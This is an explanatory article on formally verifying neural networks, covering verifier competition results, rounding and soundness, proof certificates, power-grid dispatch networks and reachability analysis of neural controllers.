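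The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now easy to verify. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. The competition also included stability conditions for a simulated quadrotor and networks that predict power-grid settings.

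The "wrong" column counts both false proofs, which are dangerous, and violations reported without a valid counterexample, which mostly waste time. Agate's developer attributes part of its total to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on one benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN made its only error on a benchmark that its own developers had designed to expose unsound verifiers by planting hard-to-find counterexamples.

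Some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if it came with a valid counterexample, so a false proof went unpenalised if no tool found a counterexample. The tool ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The designers of that benchmark had removed most cases in which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Two benchmarks reduce the risk of missing false proofs by including queries with known answers, and one of these benchmarks is built from 100 random 3-SAT puzzles.

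### Rounding and the deployed network

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In single precision, a common number format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. In double precision, the answer is 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which graphics processors may change from one run to the next.

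Rounding can affect a verifier's own calculations, so the verifier must round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to remain sound. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found only a few papers that took rounding into account. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers.

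A verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly may still prove a property that fails when the network runs on a real machine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a particular machine. They built networks that detect features of the machine, such as its number format or order of operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result matters most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier. In a network that has not been sabotaged, rounding is more likely to matter when a requirement holds by a tiny margin.

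The two networks differ in more than rounding. Developers usually convert a network to a standard file format called ONNX before verifying it, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. Software on the real machine may then merge layers or choose a different algorithm for speed. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a 6% difference in accuracy between image-recognition systems when the comparison included camera noise and image processing, which a proof about the network does not cover.

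Engineers can respond in several ways:

- **Prove a margin.** If rounding can change an inverter's output q by at most 0.001, a proof that q ≥ 0.001 in exact arithmetic guarantees q ≥ 0 on the device. The engineers must also prove the limit on rounding.
- **Use simpler arithmetic.** Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point numbers, whose rounding error has a known limit. Integers avoid the problem of ordering, but they need different verification methods.
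- **Verify the code that runs.** This is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 neural-network tasks. Without added models of the mathematical library, the tool ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms, and PeSCo declared ten false properties true.

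VNN-COMP changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's inputs had to meet the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the violation condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise tools that claimed a proof.

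### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are large programs optimized for speed, and they contain bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users have no comparable test for a "verified" result. ACT includes a partial check that samples inputs and tests whether the network's outputs fall within the verifier's bounds. This can reveal errors but cannot rule them out.

A stronger approach is for the verifier to produce a proof certificate that a second, much simpler program can check. Suppose a verifier claims that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never reaches 1.1 for x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need neuron outputs y₁ and y₂ that satisfy

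y₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, y₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5, y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.1

Adding the first two inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. The certificate only has to list the multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three. The checker confirms that the inequalities follow from the network, then does the addition. If the verifier split the problem, the certificate needs a list of multipliers for each part, and the checker also confirms that the parts cover all cases.

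The verifier Marabou produces certificates for several kinds of network. Its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. Researchers have written an exact-arithmetic checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the added precision makes checking slower. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though its organisers describe them as a long-term goal. A certificate also does not solve the deployment problem, because it concerns the same idealized network as the proof.

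### What engineers mean and what the tools accept

Engineers state requirements in metres, volts and seconds, while networks usually read rescaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call the resulting difficulty the embedding gap. Their example is a car that must stay on a road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. Its controller reads the current and previous sensor positions, x and y, and outputs a change in velocity c. The proof that the car stays on the road requires that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

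−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

The network does not read x and y directly. It reads n = (x + 4)/8 and m = (y + 4)/8, so the verifier has to check

−1.25 < c + 16n − 8m − 4 < 1.25

for n and m between about 0.094 and 0.906. An engineer who entered limits of −3.25 and 3.25 for the rescaled inputs would be checking positions from −30 to 22 metres. The verifier would correctly answer a question that nobody meant to ask.

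Daggitt and colleagues wrote Vehicle, a tool that does this translation automatically. The engineer states the requirement once, in metres, and Vehicle converts it for training and for the verifier. It then passes the result to Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, for the argument about the car's motion. Splitting the work this way makes sense because proof programs like Agda have so far handled networks of only a few hundred neurons on their own.

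Verifiers also restrict the form of a requirement. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, so to prove that a condition holds inside a circle, an engineer has to check that every point in a surrounding box either lies outside the circle or meets the condition. The competition's older specification format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not relate a network's output to its input, which the car's requirement does. One aircraft-taxiing benchmark gets around this with added connections that copy the inputs to the output. The format also could not compare two networks, and a one-line requirement for an image classifier could take thousands of lines. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports several networks and nonlinear arithmetic.

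Discrete inputs cause a different mismatch. If a robot's gripper is either open (0) or closed (1), a verifier will usually treat the input as any number from 0 to 1, so it may report a counterexample at 0.97, which can never occur. Checking each allowed value separately avoids this but quickly increases the computation required.

Nobody has a formula for every image a camera might produce, so specifications for image networks usually cover small changes to recorded images. Even these specifications are hard to verify. One network in the competition, trained to make such proofs easier, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct for only 66.0% of test images when every colour value could shift by up to 2/255 of its range. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the tool solved 99 of 100 queries, but they covered camera movements as small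 as a hundredth of a millimetre.

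## Checking neural networks that assess and dispatch the power grid

Grid operators repeat two calculations throughout the day, and neural networks can approximate both much faster. Security assessment determines whether the grid would survive a fault, such as the sudden loss of a line, at its present operating point. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits.

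If an assessment network wrongly classifies the grid as safe, operators may leave it exposed to a fault that causes a blackout. Wrongly classifying it as unsafe usually leads only to a more detailed study or an unnecessary change of generator settings. A dispatch network's settings can be needlessly expensive, or they can overload a line, which may then disconnect, shifting its power to other lines.

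### Security assessment

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis were the first to apply formal verification to neural networks for power systems. They trained networks to label operating points as safe or unsafe, then encoded each network as a mixed-integer program with one on-off variable per neuron. Their test grids had 9, 14 and 162 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect.

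"Safe" meant passing some version of the N-1 rule. The easier versions used the DC approximation, which ignores reactive power and losses and holds voltages fixed, so line flows depend linearly on generation and demand. The harder ones used the full AC equations.

| Grid | What "safe" required | Test accuracy | Unsafe points labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | DC limits hold after losing any of 6 lines | 97.8% | 15 of 1,174 |
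| 162 buses | DC limits hold after losing any of 24 lines | 99.4% | 11 of 1,493 |
| 14 buses | AC limits hold and small oscillations die out after losing any line but two | 99.8% | 0 of 1,485 |
| 162 buses | AC limits hold after losing any of 5 lines, with uncertain wind and demand | 90.5% | 609 of 13,944 |

Accuracy can be misleading here. Only 1% of the 14-bus test points were safe, so a program that labeled every point unsafe would have been 99.0% accurate.

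The networks give two scores, y₁ for "safe" and y₂ for "unsafe", and the higher one wins. To certify a region around an operating point x₀ that the network labels safe, the solver has to

minimise ε subject to |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i, and y₂(x) ≥ y₁(x)

The result is the smallest change, as a share of each input's range, that can flip the answer. No smaller change can.

On the 9-bus grid, the inputs were the output of two generators and a wind farm, plus one variable load. Verification proved that, with all four inputs starting at their minimum, one network always classified the grid as safe until some input rose by 32.7% of its range. But conventional calculations found an unsafe operating point at 31.7%, so the certified region contains points that the network labels wrongly. The proof guarantees only that the network's classification is consistent, so engineers still have to check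 it against the physics.

Testing for adversarial examples, which are small input changes that make the network's answer wrong, also requires checking whether the grid is actually safe. A small change can move the grid across the true safety boundary, so that a different answer is correct. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore recomputed the true label after each change. On the 14-bus grid, lowering four generator settings by 0.5% of their range turned a correct "safe" into a wrong "unsafe", an error on the side of caution. On the 162-bus AC grid, changes of at most 0.1% produced wrong answers for 4.2% of test points, in addition to the 9.5% that were already wrong. With changes of up to 1%, the 4.2% rose to 31.6%.

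Adding 1,152 such examples to the 9-bus training data raised test accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) later built this kind of feedback into a complete training process for a network that predicts how far a proposed North Sea wind hub is from instability.

The 2019 networks had at most 400 neurons, but verifying them could still be slow. One 9-bus proof took 473 seconds with the full network and 2.1 seconds after the researchers had set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained it. On the 162-bus DC grid, the solver had not finished after 50 minutes with the full network, but took 22 seconds with the reduced one. The network itself assessed a 14-bus operating point in 0.00007 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds for the conventional calculation.

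### The worst case for a dispatch network

A dispatch network outputs generator settings in megawatts, so engineers can measure how badly it breaks a limit. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, searched for the largest violation over all permitted demands. For generator limits, the problem is to

maximise v = max(0, p₁ − U₁, L₁ − p₁, p₂ − U₂, L₂ − p₂, …)
subject to p = F(d) and d ∈ D

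where d lists the demands, D is the permitted range, F is the network, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of generator i. For line limits, the DC approximation gives the flows as f = H(p − d), where H is a fixed matrix and p and d list the generation and demand at each bus. The violation on line j is then |fⱼ| − Cⱼ if the flow exceeds the line's capacity Cⱼ, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a city's demand d lies between 100 and 200 MW. Generator A is cheap but limited to 120 MW, and generator B supplies the rest at a higher price. The ideal setting for A is the smaller of d and 120. A small trained network might instead have learned

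p_A = d − 0.9 × ReLU(d − 115)

The solver checks two cases. If the neuron is off, d and p_A are both at most 115. If it is on, p_A = 103.5 + 0.1d, which reaches its maximum of 123.5 at d = 200. The worst violation is therefore 3.5 MW. If all demands are equally likely, the average violation is 0.6 MW, and 65% of demands cause no violation.

In this example, the worst case is at the edge of the permitted range. Venzke and colleagues also found worst cases at the edge, on grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst-case violations were up to ten times larger than the worst in their data. Training on a wider range of demands than the guarantee had to cover reduced these worst-case violations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) shows that using the known physics of the grid during training also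 reduced them.

Venzke and colleagues ran the solver to the end each time, so the worst-case violations they found are exact. A solver that stops early still gives an upper bound on the violation.

### Network equations inside the proof

Bound-propagation tools such as α,β-CROWN are much faster than general solvers, but they are designed for problems with a range for each input and a chain of layers leading to one number. Power-system problems fit this form poorly because they have hundreds of limits to check at once. They may also include variables, such as voltage angles, that are neither inputs nor outputs of the network but must satisfy the grid's equations. Under the N-1 rule, the verifier must also consider each line as on or off.

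Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, dealt with the many limits by adding layers to the network. The smaller of two numbers is

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

so one extra neuron can merge two safety margins into one. For margins of 5 and −3.5 MW, it gives 5 − 8.5 = −3.5. Repeating this in pairs reduces 68 generator margins to the worst one with 67 neurons, and the verifier can treat the result as an ordinary network.

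The test used a 300-bus DC grid and a neural network with 1,000 neurons, and let every load vary by up to 25% in either direction. α,β-CROWN found in about 6 seconds that the network could violate the real generator limits, and the general solver Gurobi took 35 seconds. With the limits raised by 20%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that the network stayed within them, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The speed-up of about 200 times was therefore measured with limits looser than the real ones.

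The grid's equations need a different reformulation. Suppose a line has a capacity of 120 MW and the physics requires its flow f to equal a generator's output p, which the network keeps between 100 and 115 MW. The safety margin is 120 − f. If the verifier uses only the limits 0 ≤ f ≤ 200, the best lower bound it can prove on the margin is −80. But f − p is zero in every physically possible case, so adding λ(f − p) to the margin, for any number λ, leaves it unchanged in those cases. With λ = 1, the sum is 120 − p, which is at least 5, so the line is safe.

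The verifier can adjust one such multiplier per equation by gradient ascent, much as α,β-CROWN already does with β for split neurons. It also needs limits on every added variable. These must be wide enough to include all real operating points, or the proof may be invalid, but making them too wide slows the search.

Chevalier and colleagues tested this second reformulation only on a four-bus grid and a four-neuron network, outside the α,β-CROWN code. The network was safe in all six cases they tried, but the bound was tight enough to prove it in only two. They did not split the problem into on and off cases, which would have tightened the bound.

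The newer specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows more kinds of constraint, but Ladner and colleagues report that tools switched to the older version when they encountered unsupported constructs.

### AC power flow on larger grids

The full AC equations are nonlinear, and a conventional program solves them by repeatedly improving a guess. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of designing a neural network to deal with this difficulty, on grids of 57 to 793 buses.

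The "power network" predicts generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the voltages and flows. This ensures that generation matches demand, but a verifier cannot pass bounds through the program's repeated guesses, so it can check only the generator settings. The "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus. Calculating the currents and powers from these voltages takes only multiplication, so a verifier can put bounds on all of them.

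The drawback of the voltage network is that its voltages may imply demands that differ from the real ones. One version for the 793-bus grid matched 98.7% of total active demand, an imbalance slightly above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable. For individual loads, the average match was 84.9%. But the voltage network was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional optimizer on this grid, while the power network was 140 times faster.

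The researchers trained each design with and without a penalty on worst-case violations. Linear bounds are differentiable, so they could add the bounds to the training objective:

loss = prediction error + violations on training data + Λ × average worst-case bound

where Λ sets the weight of the last term. During training they used the fastest, loosest bounds. Afterwards they used the full α,β-CROWN to look for the smallest violation limit it could prove. If it proves that a violation never exceeds 8, for example, the next query tries 4. If that query runs out of time, the next tries 6. The last proven number is a ceiling on the worst case.

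The table shows how far generators on the 793-bus grid exceeded their active-power limits, in per-unit values where 1 normally stands for 100 MW.

| Network | Average violation | Worst of 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, ordinary training | 0.000 | 0.00 | 38.86 |
| Power, worst-case training | 0.000 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| Voltage, ordinary training | 0.001 | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| Voltage, worst-case training | 0.001 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

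The true worst case lies between the last two columns. A ceiling of 3,820 is 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's nominal demand, so it mostly reflects how loose the bounds are. Worst-case training made the bounds much tighter but did not improve the worst test result. It also increased the voltage network's training time from 20 to 28 hours.

Giraud and colleagues describe all the limits as verified, meaning that the size of every violation has a proven upper bound, but few of these bounds are zero. Worst-case training eliminated line overloads on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, it lowered the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, but a violation of that size would still be unacceptable.

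Tests can easily miss the worst case on a grid this large. The 793-bus grid has 503 loads, each allowed to vary independently between 60% and 100% of nominal, so the box of permitted demands has 2⁵⁰³ corners, or about 10¹⁵¹. The proof covers all of them, including combinations that real customers would almost never produce. In the training data, loads tended to rise and fall together. A guarantee over only realistic combinations might be much tighter, but engineers would have to justify excluding the others.

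Narrowing the permitted range reduced nearly all of the power network's ceilings almost to zero. The voltage network still had large ceilings even in very small ranges, because the verifier's bounds on the nonlinear equations stayed loose.

### Repairing the answer

A dispatch network's mistakes matter less if a later step corrects them. The simplest repair is clamping, which replaces any generator setting outside its limits with the nearest permitted value. In the two-generator example, clamping reduces A's output from 123.5 to 120 MW, so B's must rise from 76.5 to 80 MW to keep supply equal to demand. This works only if B has the spare capacity and the lines can carry its extra power. Engineers cannot clamp voltages and line flows in the same way, because these result from the generator settings.

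Running a conventional power-flow program on the neural network's output restores the power balance but can leave lines overloaded. In tests of the power network on a 300-bus system, the worst line overload was 1.20 per unit with ordinary training and 1.77 with worst-case training. The penalty for this design covered only generator limits.

*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) builds the repair step into the network. The final layers turn a rough solution into a feasible one, for example by calculating some of the variables from the grid's equations, and training includes these layers. Once every solution is feasible, the remaining risk is excessive cost. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) searches for the demand at which the cost of a learned dispatch most exceeds the minimum. It covers DC models of grids with up to 1,354 buses, with a six-hour limit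 per problem. Wider demand ranges make the search harder.

When a repair step follows the network, the check should cover both. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, did this for a network that chooses which lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. Conventional optimization takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. After the network has chosen, an optimizer resets the generators to serve as many customers as possible. The worst case is therefore

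max over inputs of (min over generator settings of unserved demand)

The inputs include demand and the fire risk of the lines. To make the problem solvable, the researchers replaced the AC equations with simpler ones that can only underestimate unserved demand. They then searched for bad inputs by following gradients, which took about 30 seconds for a network with 9.6 million parameters.

With the full AC equations restored, the worst cases found by the search left 2.6 to 3.6 times as much demand unserved as the worst of 100 random samples on a 24-bus grid, and 1.2 to 1.4 times as much on the 118-bus grid. On a 14-bus grid, the bad inputs combined high active demand with low reactive demand, possibly because low reactive demand leads the network to switch off more lines.

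As with falsification, the search may miss worse inputs, so its result is only a lower bound on the worst case. The figures also include demand that even the best possible switching plan would have left unserved, because switching off lines to prevent fires can cut off customers.

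## Computing every state a controlled machine can reach

Reachability analysis examines a neural network together with a model of the machine it controls, because a proof about the network alone limits the commands it can give but not where those commands take the machine. The analysis starts from a set of states and computes another set that is certain to contain every state the closed loop can enter within a given time. If that set contains no unsafe state and the model of the machine is right, no run from those starting states can fail within that time.

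### One sampling period at a time

Most tools repeat a short cycle:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's actions over that set, usually by bound propagation.
3. Bound the plant's motion over one sampling period, for every state in the set and every action within the bounds.
4. Take the set at the end of the period as the new starting set and return to step 2.

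We can use the quadrotor height controller u = 2e − v in place of a network here. If the distance still to climb, e, is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres and the speed v is between 0.1 and 0.3 m/s, the commanded acceleration u is between 2(0.4) − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2(0.6) − 0.1 = 1.1 m/s². After 0.02 seconds, e is between 0.394 and 0.598 metres and v is between 0.11 and 0.322 m/s.

These limits hold at the end of the period, but a machine can also hit something before then. Many tools therefore compute a flowpipe, a set that contains every state the machine can reach during the period. The network's command stays constant during that time, so *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) treats it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. Some proofs cover only a simulator's step-by-step formula. Extending those in *Chebyshev Polynomial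 Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) to continuous motion would take two more error bounds.

The method is sound because no step omits a reachable state. If one set contains every state the machine can be in now, and the next contains every state that can follow from those, then the next set is also complete. But each set is an over-approximation, so it may also contain states the machine can't reach.

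To prove a safety requirement, the tool checks that none of the sets contains an unsafe state. To prove that the machine reaches a goal, it checks that one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal. If a set partly overlaps the unsafe region, the tool returns "unknown", because the machine may be unable to reach any of the states in the overlap. A single run that violates the requirement is enough to prove a violation. The tool CORA searches for such a run by random simulation, then recomputes it with guaranteed bounds in case rounding or integration errors produced the violation.

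The analysis can also run backwards, from the unsafe states to all the states that could lead to them. The machine is safe if none of its starting states is among them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis.

### How small errors grow

The upper limit on speed in the quadrotor example is slightly too high because it combines a speed of 0.3 m/s with an acceleration of 1.1 m/s², which the controller commands only at 0.1 m/s. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant's gives v′ = 0.98v + 0.04e, which lies between 0.114 and 0.318 m/s. The box is only 0.008 m/s too wide, but the next step starts from this wider box and adds more error. After 250 steps, or five seconds, the computed range for the distance still to climb is 2.4 kilometres wide, although the true range has shrunk to 2.4 centimetres.

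Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN can bound the controller and a step-by-step model of the plant as a single function. In this example, that removes the first error and reduces the range after five seconds to 28 metres, which is still too wide to be useful. The remaining error arises because a box gives the limits of e and v but not how the two are related, so each new step includes combinations that the previous step had ruled out.

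Suppose, for example, that the plant rotates its state by 45° in every step, as an oscillating system might. If the possible states start as an upright square with sides of length 1, the smallest upright box around them after one step has sides of length √2. The next step rotates that box, and the upright box around the result is larger by another factor of √2. After ten steps, the sides are (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as long, although the true set has not grown.

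*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods for learned controllers often suffered from large errors of this kind. Splitting the starting set, as in branch and bound, can reduce them. So can bounding several steps in one calculation, which preserves the relations between steps but makes each calculation larger. A third option is to enclose the reachable states in a shape that fits them more closely than a box.

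### Shapes that fit better than boxes

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of arrows g₁, …, g_m called generators. It contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1

An upright square has two generators, one horizontal and one vertical. The tool rotates the square exactly by rotating its generators. A zonotope also gives the exact 2.4 centimetres for the quadrotor, because that closed loop is linear. With a neural network or a nonlinear plant, each step adds an error term and therefore new generators. Tools sometimes merge generators to keep the list short, which brings back some of the error.

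Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the multipliers. The points (α, α²), for instance, form a curved arc, which an ordinary zonotope could only enclose in a shape with straight sides. A Taylor model writes the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x differs from x − x³/6 by at most 0.5⁵/120, or about 0.00026. Because the polynomial depends on the starting state, the tool tracks which starting states lead to which later states.

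| Shape | What the tool stores | Exact for | Used in the 2026 competition by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Two limits per variable | Scaling or shifting each variable separately | immrax, which also uses other flat-sided shapes |
| Zonotope | A centre and generators | Linear functions | JuliaReach, for the network |
| Polynomial zonotope | The same, with products and powers of the multipliers | Polynomials | CORA |
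| Taylor model | A polynomial and an error interval | Polynomials up to a chosen degree | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, for the plant |

Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the point around which they are built, and they can be badly wrong over wide sets. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²), which equals 1/26 at x = 1, where its degree-10 Taylor polynomial around zero gives about −9.4 million. Higher degrees make the error larger. They propose using Chebyshev polynomials instead, which spread the error over the whole interval. For x between −1 and 1, their degree-10 enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the function's true range, while the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide. The change helps most with functions that switch sharply, such as a controller that blends two modes of operation, and makes no difference if the whole closed loop is polynomial.

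### Twelve control tasks and four tools

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests these methods on closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the docking spacecraft's has two of 256. The competition for networks on their own included far larger networks. None of the 12 benchmarks is an energy system.

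The table shows most of the results for three of the tools. A dash means that the tool has no listed result.

| Task | State variables | Control period | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Steered vehicle | 4 | 0.2 s | 10 s | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s |
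| Cart on a spring | 4 | 1 s | 20 s | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.05 s | 1 s | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 4 | 0.05 s | 1 s | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | 4 | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | violated, 5.6 s | violated, 1.2 s | violated, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 0.1 s | 2 s | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |
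| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 0.1 s | 3 s | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | undecided | – | undecided |
| Navigation robot, standard training | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation robot, robust training | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
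| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | undecided | – |

The quadrotor starts within 0.4 metres of the origin along each axis, with each component of its velocity at most 0.4 m/s. It has to climb to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there. CORA proved this for the whole starting set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour because it had to split the set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth as wide, so its proof covers a trillionth of the original volume.

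All three tools found violations for the airplane and for one of the double pendulums. The airplane fails when it starts with every speed and angle at its highest permitted value. The failing pendulum controller is labeled "more robust" in the benchmark, but it must meet a stricter limit. It must keep every angle and speed within 1.5, while the "less robust" one may go up to 2, so the results do not show which controller is better.

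The spacecraft must stay under a speed limit that falls as it nears its target. JuliaReach proved that it does so for half the range of starting speeds, but nobody has proved it for the full range. Simulated runs looked stable, while the set of reachable states computed by CORA grew rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The thin margin probably contributes too. At the closest and fastest starting point, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s against a limit of 0.403 m/s, so the proof fails if the computed set overestimates the speed there by 2%.

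The cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, is hard to verify because the controller acts 500 times in ten seconds and the cart and pole must settle to within 0.001 of their targets. CORA proved that they do after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original volume of starting states. CROWN-Reach's undecided result is listed under "Balancing," which seems to be the same task.

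The navigation robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Its designers trained one controller in the usual way and a second on whole sets of states at once, to make its actions less sensitive to small changes in the state. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Developers who need a proof may therefore gain more by changing the training than by waiting for a better tool.

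The tools improved only modestly between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, which used the same 12 benchmarks. The four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts, though JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote part of the software.

### Why some verdicts conflict

The fourth tool, immrax, reported six results, most of them computed very quickly. It proved the cruise controller safe in 0.12 seconds. But it found that the single pendulum's requirement was violated, while the other three tools proved that it was met. The results differ because the benchmark's controller measures the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between, while immrax models the network as responding continuously. These are different closed loops, so both results can be right. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had noted the same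 conflict a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

They also list the attitude controller as a conflict, but the 2026 evidence for that is less clear. The results table records a violation for immrax, while the accompanying text describes the controller as verified. The benchmark's description also says the aim is to show that the requirement does not hold, whereas the other three tools prove that it does.

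In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, nine small networks take turns advising the pilot, who may respond to most advice with any of three accelerations. The requirement covers every possible choice, but the tools checked only fixed strategies. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. JuliaReach tried only the first. When the aircraft starts with a climb rate of −22.5, it stays safe with the first pilot but not with the second, so checking only the middle strategy would have missed the violations. These violations are valid counterexamples to the full requirement, because the pilot may choose those accelerations, but the proofs do not cover pilots who vary their choices.

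### How often the controller acts

A controller that acts more often usually controls better, but it is harder to verify because the tool has to bound the network's output more times over the same period. The hotel cooling controller acts every five minutes, so verifying a day of operation takes 288 steps. If an inverter's controller acted every 10 microseconds, checking that the voltage recovers within two seconds would take 200,000 steps.

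In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured this effect on an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway, with a neural network in place of the camera. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. They then counted the cells from which the aircraft provably never leaves the runway.

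| Control rate | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The fall to zero is caused by the method, not the controller. The cells are roughly 16 centimetres wide, and at 100 actions per second an aircraft heading 10° off course moves sideways by less than a centimetre per step. If its enclosure touches the next cell, the method counts that whole cell as reachable, so the computed position can drift much faster than the real one.

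For continuous control, the researchers replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. The formula and the plant together form an ordinary set of differential equations, which CORA can analyse without stepping through individual commands. This analysis found 84% of the cells safe, provided the network stays within those margins. Neither of two leading network verifiers could settle whether it does for about 80% of the cells, even with up to 12 hours per query. In a few other cells, they found that the network exceeded its margin by about 5%. Widening all the margins by 10% lowered the safe share only to 83%, but most of the checks remained undecided, so the 84% is still a promising but unproven estimate.

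### A camera in the loop

Reachability analysis needs a model of every part of the loop, including the camera. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to generate the camera image from the state. This network and the controller together form one larger network that takes the state and returns an action, so the usual methods apply. The generated images often have to be much simpler than the real ones. In the runway example, they shrank from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey.

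The same position can produce many images because light and weather change. Early image models represented this variation with random inputs that had no physical meaning, so engineers could not tell which conditions a given range of inputs covered. To be safe, they had to allow a wide range, which made the computed sets of reachable states very large.

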